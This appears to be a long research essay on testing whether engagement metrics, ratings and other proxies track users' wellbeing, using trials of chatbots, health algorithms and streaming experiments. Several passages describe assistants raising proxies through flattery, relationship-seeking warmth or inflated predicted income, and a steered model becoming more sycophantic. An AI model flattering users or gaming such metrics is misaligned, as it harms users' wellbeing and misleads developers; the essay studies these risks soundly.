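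Subgroup results are also easy to overinterpret. To claim that a relationship differs between groups, a tester has to examine the difference itself. Among men, those who used a larger share of their conversations for emotional support tended to rate their capabilities lower, while Anthropic found no clear relationship among women. But the difference between the two relationships was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that emotional use is worse for men.

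A proxy can also correlate well with need inside every group and still treat the groups unfairly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted each patient's future care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, reports that the software predicted costs accurately. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. At the same score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

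No check of the cost predictions against actual costs would have exposed this, because the predictions were right. The researchers had to compare people with equal scores on something closer to need. A tester can do the same with the regression

*R* = *α* + *βP* + *γG* + *δPG*,

where *R* is the report, *P* the proxy, and *G* is 1 for people in the group of interest and 0 for everyone else. If *γ* and *δ* are both zero, a given proxy score goes with the same average report in both groups. A negative *γ* with *δ* at zero means that people in the group are worse off than others with the same score. If *δ* is not zero, the gap between the groups varies with the score.

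Obermeyer and colleagues used clinical data, including signs of uncontrolled illness, as their benchmark instead of asking patients how they felt about their lives. They therefore avoided differences in how groups use response scales, which can make *γ* negative even when the proxy treats both groups alike. Calibration questions help with this problem, as do factual questions that leave less room for interpretation.

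### Counting views and counting people

In 2021, Instagram's owner, Meta, had two measures of harm on the platform that gave very different results. It published the prevalence of harmful content, meaning the share of all views that went to content that broke its rules. For bullying and harassment, this was 0.05% to 0.06% in the third quarter. An internal survey that year asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. According to a complaint that a group of US states filed against Meta in 2023, 28% had witnessed bullying and 8% had been its target. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant to Instagram, told a Senate subcommittee that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the same seven days.

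Both sets of figures could be accurate. If a share *p* of views is harmful and a person sees *n* posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

provided that the harmful posts are spread evenly. For someone who sees 300 posts a day, with *p* at 0.05%, the chance is about 65%. Rare content can therefore reach most users within a week. People may also feel bullied by posts that the rules permit, which a count of violations leaves out however carefully the company makes it.

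The survey covered bad experiences but not life satisfaction, so it can't show how much these experiences affected people's lives. But it counted people, and a developer who wants to know how many users have bad experiences needs a proxy that also counts people.

### Too few people at the extremes

A correlation measures how closely data fit a straight line, so it can miss a bend like the one in the example of the two free hours. To find a bend, the tester divides people into bands by proxy value and compares the average reported wellbeing in each band, paying most attention to the highest band.

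HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that even the heaviest 1% of users in Anthropic's study gave no indication of lower wellbeing. But 1% of the 2,192 people studied is only 22 people. The margin of error around their average is 1.96/√22, or about 0.42 SDs, so they could be considerably less satisfied than everyone else without the study detecting it. For the top 5%, about 110 people, the margin is 0.19 SDs. A developer can narrow these margins by inviting more people from the extremes of use, then weighting the overall average to compensate.

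### A language model's guess in place of an answer

Asking people how satisfied they are is slow, so a developer may prefer to have a language model estimate it. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models details of each person's circumstances and attitudes, such as income, health and country, and compared the predictions with the person's own life satisfaction score. The models' predictions were off by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, so the language models were less accurate than a method that needs much less computation.

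The errors were largest for people who reported a life satisfaction of 4 or lower, who are the most important people for a welfare measure to identify. The models also understated differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey, but mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5 in the predictions. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the predicted effects for these countries were near or below zero.

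One explanation is that the models' predictions reflect how people write about wellbeing more than what surveys find. Most of the models gave too much weight to education, and all gave too little to the feeling of freedom. The researchers tested this explanation by giving the models made-up findings, such as that "listening to unicorn voices" affects life satisfaction. Three of the four models then shifted their predictions for similarly worded statements that the findings had not mentioned.

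Those were small or early models. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six reproduced the rise in average life satisfaction with income, though somewhat too steeply. They also captured the greater variety of answers among poorer people, but understated the spread of life satisfaction within income groups by 24% to 60%.

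Even good predictions can vary less than people's real answers. If a person's profile explains a share *k* of the variation in life satisfaction, the best possible predictions have an SD of only √*k* times the real one. With *k* at 0.2, they would understate the spread by 55%, much as several of the models did. The narrower spread becomes a problem when someone uses the predictions in place of people's own answers. Suppose average life satisfaction is 7 and scores are roughly normal. With the SD of 2.17 that Powdthavee found among people, about 12% would score 4 or lower. With an SD of 0.9, close to that of Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, only about 0.3% would, so the results would miss nearly all of the dissatisfied people.

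Powdthavee also changed only the stated income in 2,000 people's profiles and found that Claude Sonnet 5's average prediction rose strongly with income. A system rewarded for raising such a score could therefore do so by making its users look richer.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a language model to grade ten AI models against written criteria, such as whether they supported a user's own learning, in 48,540 simulated conversations. A majority of the expert panel agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about half of the cases, and the reported kappa of 0.667 means that the result was two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviours that experts describe. But the users were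 simulated, so nobody could ask them whether their lives had improved.

### Agreement without a causal link

A proxy could pass every comparison so far, yet a developer who raises it might not help users. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI. If self-knowledge leads to intentional use in this way, a prompt that asks users to state a purpose before each conversation might raise their intentionality scores without changing the rest of their lives.

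A correlation of zero is no more conclusive about cause. Let *U* be a person's use of an assistant and *Z* their general good fortune, both with an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and suppose that

*W* = −0.1*U* + 0.5*Z* + *e*,

where *e* is unrelated to either. The covariance of use and wellbeing is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is exactly zero. Every extra hour does a little harm, but fortunate people use the assistant more, and the two effects cancel. Nothing in the correlation would reveal this to a tester who had not measured *Z*.

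Something similar may be true of real assistants. Anthropic found almost no relationship between how much people used its assistant and how they rated their relationships. But in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the two-week group became slightly less lonely relative to the one-day group. The products and questions differ, so the trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it does mean that a developer can't take a near-zero correlation as evidence that use is harmless.

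## Testing whether raising the proxy raises reported wellbeing

To find out whether raising a proxy helps people, a developer has to change the product for some randomly chosen users, then ask both groups of users about their lives. Random assignment balances the groups for good fortune, free time and any other differences that existed beforehand. Each experiment measures the effect of only one change. Developers who adopt a proxy plan to judge hundreds of later changes by the proxy alone, so they also need to know whether a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on reported wellbeing.

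### When medicine lets one outcome replace another

A cancer trial that counts deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure whether a treatment shrinks tumours instead. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early or cheap outcome that predicts a treatment's effect on a later or more expensive one. A drug could shrink tumours and still shorten lives by damaging the heart, so the tendency of patients with smaller tumours to live longer isn't enough to make tumour size a reliable surrogate.

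The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989. He called a surrogate valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four criteria that follow from this. For a product change *Z*, a proxy *P* and reported wellbeing *R*, they are:

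1. The change affects *R*.
2. The change affects *P*.
3. *R* depends on *P*.
4. Among people with the same *P*, knowing who received the change says nothing more about *R*.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. A tester who has all three quantities from one experiment can fit

*R* = *α* + *τZ* + *βP* + *e*,

where the criterion requires *τ* to be zero. But a survey that is too small to detect *τ* will pass almost any proxy, so the tester should report the margin of error around *τ* and not just that it was "not significant".

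The same regression can also reject a good proxy. Suppose a new feature makes everyone use an assistant more, and free time again raises both use and life satisfaction. People who have the feature and use the assistant for an hour a day would have used it less without the feature. On average, they have less free time than people who use it for an hour without the feature, so they are less satisfied. *τ* is therefore negative even if the feature harmed nobody. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe the same problem in streaming services and consider it very common. Prentice's standard thus assumes that the change affects wellbeing only through the proxy and that nothing unmeasured influences both the proxy and wellbeing.

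*Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a review of cancer research, calls the standard scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. Meeting the standard also validates a surrogate only for the kind of treatment tested, since the same surrogate can fail for another.

### Combining several surrogates

A single proxy rarely captures all the effects of a change. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, called surrogates, into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome predicted for a person from their surrogate values and background characteristics. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their surrogate values. The second records the surrogates and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers use the second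 dataset to learn how the surrogates predict the long-term outcome, then apply that prediction to the people in the experiment.

If the relationships are linear, the calculation is short. Say that a new version of an assistant raises completed tasks by 0.10 SD and lowers time with friends by 0.05 SD. In the other dataset, an extra SD of completed tasks goes with 0.2 SD more life satisfaction, and an extra SD of time with friends goes with 0.4 SD more. The predicted effect on life satisfaction is

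0.10 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.

A developer who looked only at completed tasks would have predicted a gain of 0.02. But the index is right only if three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | People with and without the change are comparable, given their recorded characteristics | Users choose for themselves whether to try the new version |
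| Surrogacy | The change tells us nothing more about wellbeing once we know the surrogates | The new version worsens sleep, which none of the surrogates records |
| Comparability | The surrogates predict wellbeing in the same way in both datasets | The new version flatters people, so a thumbs-up no longer means what it did |

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness, but it doesn't ensure surrogacy. Athey and colleagues point out that nobody can test surrogacy when no dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting direct reports of wellbeing in at least some of its experiments.

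Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests.

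The result is encouraging, but it relied on early employment to predict later employment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who broadly agreed that the short-run version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a surrogate for the long-run version. For wellbeing, that would mean using an early direct report, such as life satisfaction after one month, to predict life satisfaction after a year. Predicting wellbeing from minutes and clicks is harder because they measure a different kind of thing.

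### How the proxy can rise while wellbeing falls

Suppose an update gives an assistant a warmer tone. Sessions become 0.25 SD longer, and each SD of session length adds 0.2 SD to wellbeing because users get more help, so the longer sessions add 0.05 SD. But people also start confiding in the assistant instead of seeing friends, which subtracts 0.12 SD. The total effect on wellbeing is

0.25 × 0.2 − 0.12 = −0.07.

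The proxy rises and wellbeing falls by 0.07 SD, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that neither a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome nor a known positive effect of the surrogate on the outcome is enough to rule the paradox out. So even a developer who had proved that longer sessions improve wellbeing would not have ruled it out.

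*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Wellbeing must tend to be higher where the proxy is higher. The change must not reduce the share of people above any given proxy value. Among people with the same proxy value, those who received the change must be at least as well off as those who didn't. The warmer tone can satisfy the first two conditions, but it fails the third because its users have lost time with friends.

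Sometimes the paradox arises even though the change affects wellbeing only through the proxy. Bibaut and colleagues describe a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers while slightly reducing it among those likely to cancel. Average viewing goes up and so do cancellations. The equivalent for an assistant might look like this:

| Half of the users | Change in use | Wellbeing gained per SD of use | Change in wellbeing |
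|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable people | +0.3 SD | 0.1 SD | +0.03 SD |
| Isolated people | −0.1 SD | 0.6 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Average | +0.1 SD | | −0.015 SD |

In this case, everybody benefits from using the assistant more, and average use has increased, but the people who benefited most now use it less. A tester can detect this by comparing the effects on the proxy in different groups.

The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but they named changes to content quality as an exception. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users saw posts ranked with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Like clickbait, flattery may please people at first but leave them worse off later. However, the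 experts were mostly comparing business outcomes at two dates, so their experience is weak evidence about how often engagement and wellbeing diverge.

### Plotting the effects of many experiments

A developer that has surveyed users in many past experiments can examine the relationship directly by plotting each experiment as a point on a chart, with its effect on the proxy on the horizontal axis and its effect on reported wellbeing on the vertical axis. The warmer tone would fall in the lower right.

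This comparison can give a different result from a correlation across people. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and conversions (actions such as signing up). People who click more may also convert more, but a change that makes content more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce conversions. The developer chooses which changes to make, so its decisions should depend on how the changes' effects on the proxy relate to their effects on reported wellbeing.

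The slope of a line through the points estimates how much reported wellbeing changes for each unit of change in the proxy. The scatter around the line indicates how far a single change may depart from that average. The share of experiments in which the two effects have opposite signs is the easiest figure to interpret, because it indicates how often a developer who followed the proxy would have made people worse off. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of *r*, that share is

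arccos(*r*) / π.

If the effects of changes on the proxy and on reported wellbeing have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the changes that raise the proxy lower reported wellbeing. At a correlation of 0.9, about one in seven still do. Noise moves the measured share towards a half, so a tester should also count how often the two effects have opposite signs among experiments with clear effects on both measures.

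Overall agreement can overstate how well a proxy predicts results when most of them fall into one category. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict the 63-day effects of 1,098 versions that Netflix had tried on its members. The prediction and the result agreed about 95% of the time on whether the effect was clearly positive, clearly negative or neither. But about 79% of the 63-day results were neither, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time.

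Their other figures are more useful. Of the versions that the index would have selected for launch, 79% had a clearly positive 63-day effect. It would have selected 65% of all versions with such an effect, and none with a clearly negative one. This is a good record, though the first 14 days were part of the 63-day outcome, and a click has no such overlap with a life satisfaction score.

### When both effects come from the same users

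Most experiments measure the proxy and the outcome on the same people, and this can create a slope where none exists. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average. In one experiment, the group with the new version may happen to include slightly more cheerful people, who give more thumbs-ups and also report higher life satisfaction, so both measured effects are too high. In another experiment, that group may include slightly fewer cheerful people, so both are too low. When the experiments are plotted on the chart, these errors make the proxy appear to predict wellbeing.

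Take a proxy whose true slope is 0. Its true effects vary across experiments with an SD of 0.01, the sampling errors in both measured effects also have an SD of 0.01, and those errors correlate at 0.5. The fitted slope is the covariance of the measured effects divided by the variance of the measured proxy effects:

(0 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.00005 / 0.0002 = 0.25.

A useless proxy therefore appears to raise wellbeing by a quarter of a unit for each unit the proxy rises. A harmful proxy can also appear useful. If the true slope were −0.2, the fitted slope would be 0.15.

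Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help, because each has the same kind of error and the estimate only converges on 0.25. Having four times as many users in each experiment does help, because it halves the errors and lowers the fitted slope to 0.1. Bibaut and colleagues saw this effect in 96 comparisons at Netflix, where the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

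The remedy is to split the users of each experiment into two random halves, *A* and *B*, and to measure the effect on the proxy in *A* and the effect on reported wellbeing in *B*. Different people now supply the two errors, so the errors no longer correlate. Each half has fewer people, which doubles the error variance, but the slope is now

0 / (0.01² + 2 × 0.01²) = 0.

Splitting leaves one problem. If the true slope isn't zero, noise in the proxy effect pulls the estimate towards zero, so that a true slope of 0.5 would come out as 0.17. Measuring the proxy in both halves fixes this:

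slope = Cov(proxy effect in *A*, wellbeing effect in *B*) / Cov(proxy effect in *A*, proxy effect in *B*).

The denominator contains only the true variation in the proxy's effects, and the formula returns 0.5. This method also keeps survey costs down, because the proxy comes from logs for everyone and only the people in half *B* have to answer a survey.

A tester who can't split old data can still find out how serious the problem is by running placebo experiments, as Sigerson and colleagues suggest. The tester randomly reshuffles the labels for who received the change. The true effects are then all zero, so any slope that appears comes from shared error. In the example, that slope would be 0.5.

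Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, disputes whether removing shared error always helps. He ranked 69 candidate proxies using 262 past experiments and found that subtracting the shared error made the ranking worse. In his data, metrics that tracked the business goal across customers also tended to track it across experiments, so the shared error carried useful information. That may not be true of wellbeing, since a flattering assistant can raise ratings without improving anyone's life. A tester also usually needs to know whether a particular slope is above zero, and shared error biases that estimate. Provenzano himself used separate halves of the data to judge the proxies. When he used the same customers to make the decision and measure its result, the apparent benefit of choosing a proxy without correction more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

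### Predicting experiments on a chatbot

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) reports a validation of this kind on a conversational assistant at Meta. The proxy is available before any user sees a new version. The new version answers 4,832 stored conversations, and a classifier scores each answer for how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula then combines the difference in scores with three other features to predict how the new version will change engagement. One of these features is whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

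The researchers fixed the formula and applied it to later experiments without adjusting it. In the final batch, they compared its predictions with seven-day results for 113 pairs of versions from eight experiments. They counted a prediction only when its interval excluded zero. Their main score, F1, is

2 × correct predictions / (all predictions + all clear results).

| Pairs compared | Method | Predictions | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
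|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 78 in the same tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 in the same tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 35 in different tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 in different tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |

The headline improvement comes almost entirely from pairs in different tiers, where the classifier nearly always predicted the wrong direction and the tier feature reversed those predictions. Within a tier, the gain of 3.7 points could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues say that most of the comparisons their teams need are within a tier. One experiment supplied 36 of the 113 pairs, and when every experiment counts equally, the full formula's F1 is 63.0%. The predictions came before the experiments, but the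 researchers chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results.

Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare, and that the six-hour measure can't distinguish people who return because the assistant helped from people who return because it didn't. They use the proxy to choose which versions to test, and leave launch decisions to experiments and human review. A developer could follow the same procedure with reported wellbeing as the outcome. They would settle on a formula and record its predictions before running the experiments, then count how many predictions were in the wrong direction. The reversal between tiers is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

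### How much evidence is enough

One well-run experiment can show that a proxy is bad. Learning a surrogate index takes more experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues put the minimum at one long-run experiment for each surrogate in the index. With five surrogates and only four experiments, many different sets of weights would fit the results perfectly.

Meeting that minimum doesn't make the estimate precise. In the example with separate halves and a true slope of 0, 100 experiments with about 20,000 people in each group would give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.48 around the slope, too wide to tell a helpful proxy from a harmful one. If the changes were strong enough to have five times the effect on the proxy, 20 experiments of the same size would reduce the margin to about ±0.13. A developer should therefore include some large changes, such as a much warmer and a much cooler tone, instead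 of relying on hundreds of minor adjustments.

The number of experiments can also overstate the evidence. If *d* is how far an experiment's proxy effect lies from the average, the effective number of experiments is

(Σ*d*²)² / Σ*d*⁴.

With 98 experiments at a distance of 1 and two at a distance of 10, the effective number of experiments is 4.4, because the two at 10 largely determine the fitted line. For the typical proxy, Provenzano's 262 experiments had an effective number of about ten. A tester should refit the line without the most influential experiments and check whether the slope persists.

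The experiments must also resemble the changes the developer plans to judge. The experts in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works only within a class of experiments, so one learned from changes to notifications may mislead about changes to ranking. In the warmer-tone example, if changes differed only in how warm the tone was, wellbeing would fall by 0.07 SD for every 0.25 SD increase in session length, a slope of −0.28. Across changes that lengthen sessions only by giving more help, the slope would be +0.2. Fitting one line to both kinds of change could give a slope near zero, which would be wrong for both. The tester should fit the line separately for changes to tone, memory, answer length and reminders, or fit it on all but one class and see how well it predicts the class left out.

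Past experiments are also a biased sample. Platforms tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have fewer long-run results for harmful changes. A developer can reduce this gap by continuing to survey participants after withdrawing a change.

Finally, a slope fitted on small changes may not predict the effect of large ones. Bibaut and colleagues show that such a slope approximates the average local gradient, and that the error grows with the size of the changes and the curvature of the relationship. In the earlier example of the two free hours, small experiments on people who spend half an hour with the assistant would give a slope of about 1.33. Extending that slope in a straight line would predict a gain of 1.33 from a whole extra hour, but the actual gain is zero.

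Training a system on the proxy makes many small changes that add up to a large one, so even if each change passes its test, the system can end up outside the range the developer tested. To measure the combined effect, the developer can keep a random group of users on the old version while the others receive a year of updates, then ask both groups about their wellbeing.

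## What randomised trials of AI systems and social media have found

Most published trials change one feature of a product, or take the product away for a while, and then measure both a proxy and self-reported wellbeing. Each trial therefore provides only one or two comparisons between the effect on a proxy and the effect on wellbeing. The most common result so far is that the proxy rises while wellbeing, measured weeks later, stays the same. Some trials found small harms, while others found benefits, mostly straight after a conversation or among people who already had symptoms.

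### Ratings of a warmer assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given after a conversation indicate how a month with an assistant affects people. They built a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a chosen behaviour. Adding this one made the model relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it wanted to get to know the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers varied the dose with a multiplier, *λ*, set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

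The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one dose. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who started, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

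The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (*λ* above 0) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (*λ* below 0). The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
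| Their mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

"Engaging" here refers to how people rated the product, not how much they used it. Everyone had the same schedule of sessions, so the trial can't show whether a warmer model would have kept people talking for longer.

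The advantage in engagingness also shrank. It was 11 points in the first session and about 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, and over the 19 steps between those sessions this comes to

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 6.8 points.

A developer who tested each model in a single conversation would have measured almost three times the advantage that remained a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for training from single interactions.

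Ratings of appeal peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around *λ* = 0.5, and fell at the highest dose. The researchers also had a language model score 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a *λ* of about 0.28. A developer who followed the ratings would therefore avoid building an extremely effusive assistant, but would still make the typical 2025 model warmer, with no gain in health.

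### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can keep returning to a game that gives less and less enjoyment. Parfit's imaginary drug is the extreme case, since it creates wanting without any liking. This matters for choosing a proxy because a rating after a session mostly records liking, while return visits mostly record wanting.

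Kirk and colleagues measured liking through ratings of engagingness and likeability. They measured wanting through what they call separation distress, which is how far people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the groups, and faster with relationship-seeking models, while those models' appeal was fading. At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking models also scored 5.8 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

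This pattern does not by itself show harm, because attachment also normally deepens in a friendship as novelty fades. But Kirk and colleagues argue that friends normally come to feel better understood. In their trial, participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with relationship-seeking models.

There are two reasons for caution about the rise in wanting. Most of the increase in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so the approaching end of the study may have caused much of it. As a behavioural measure, the researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye, which took extra time, and finishing at once. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, but participants using relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely, on average, to do so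 than those using relationship-avoiding ones.

The researchers checked whether each participant's liking and wanting trended up or down. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Relationship-seeking models added one such person for every 23 users, or about 4 percentage points. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was one more such person for every 11 users than among people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding model. These counts include people whose trends were barely above or below zero, and they aren't diagnoses of dependence. They suggest that developers should record liking and wanting separately for each user, because averages don't show which users' liking and wanting are moving in opposite directions.

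### A month of conversations and people's health

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The trial found no effect, and the intervals were narrow enough that relationship-seeking models are unlikely to have improved emotional health by more than 0.05 SD compared with relationship-avoiding ones. On a 0 to 10 scale with an SD of 2 points, that is a tenth of a point.

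People's mood did improve straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, although this benefit also faded over the month. A tester who asked about feelings only at the end of each session would have seen both the ratings and the direct reports rise, and would have approved the relationship-seeking model.

Assigning people to emotional conversations rather than policy debates slightly harmed their emotional health, which was 0.06 SD lower at the end of the month (interval −0.11 to −0.01). They rated the model 3.9 points more likeable in the first session and 2.1 points more likeable over the whole month, but rated the conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Helpfulness ratings therefore moved in the same direction as emotional health, while likeability ratings moved in the opposite direction. Changing the model's warmth had affected neither helpfulness ratings nor health. Two comparisons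 from one trial can't validate a proxy, but they give a developer some reason to prefer "Was this helpful?" to "Did you like this?".

Kirk and colleagues used a second study to find out whether emotional conversations did damage or only took the place of something better. In it, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to the model once and answered the health questions again about a month later. People who had a month of emotional conversations ended up about as healthy as those who had a single conversation (a difference of 0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07). People who had a month of policy debates ended up healthier, by a reported 0.09 SD. The printed interval of 0.08 to 0.25 is not centred on that estimate, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

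The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they did not randomise people between the two studies. If the people in the month-long study would have ended up 0.05 SD healthier anyway, the same figures would mean emotional conversations did slight harm.

The main comparison also has limits. It is between a warm assistant and a cold one, so it can't show how either affects people compared with using no assistant. Even in 2025, the model was far smaller than the leading systems. Higher doses of the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial doesn't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

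### Advice that people follow

A developer might reasonably prefer a proxy that records what people do after they close the app. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested one such proxy, whether people act on an assistant's advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

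By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. More than 60% followed advice even when its consequences were serious. But wellbeing, measured as one score from ten questionnaires, was 0.09 lower straight after the conversation among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, so no one group seems to have suffered extra harm that was missed in the average.

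Comparing people within the trial would have led a developer to the opposite conclusion, that the proxy was strongly supported. At the follow-up, those who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by at least as much, so the difference may be because people who act on suggestions were more ready to make changes.

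The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale, and this gap was almost the same whether they had received advice on a serious personal problem or chatted about hobbies. This is a good reason not to treat users' own verdicts on a product as evidence of its effect.

Personalisation raised both the proxy and wellbeing. When the model knew people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). In the same trial, discussing a problem instead of hobbies raised advice-following by 16 percentage points, with no gain in wellbeing. The relationship between advice-following and wellbeing under one of these changes would therefore have mispredicted the effect of the other. Even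 with personalised advice, people were no better off than those who discussed hobbies.

Participants had a single conversation and self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and an extra filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. All groups talked to a chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues cannot tell whether both kinds of conversation were good for people or neither was.

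Repeated conversations also change how people see the assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model with no personal information, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a summary of a questionnaire about them. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the model seemed.

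A rating from the first day is therefore a poor guide to a rating from the fifth. But everyone had five sessions, so the trial had no comparison group for repeated use. Some of the change could have come from the new topic each day or from practice with the questionnaire. The study was mainly about closeness, overreliance and what people disclose to an AI system, so it provides little evidence about wellbeing. Akbulut and colleagues planned a sample of 1,140 people to detect effects of 0.30 SD, so they could have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

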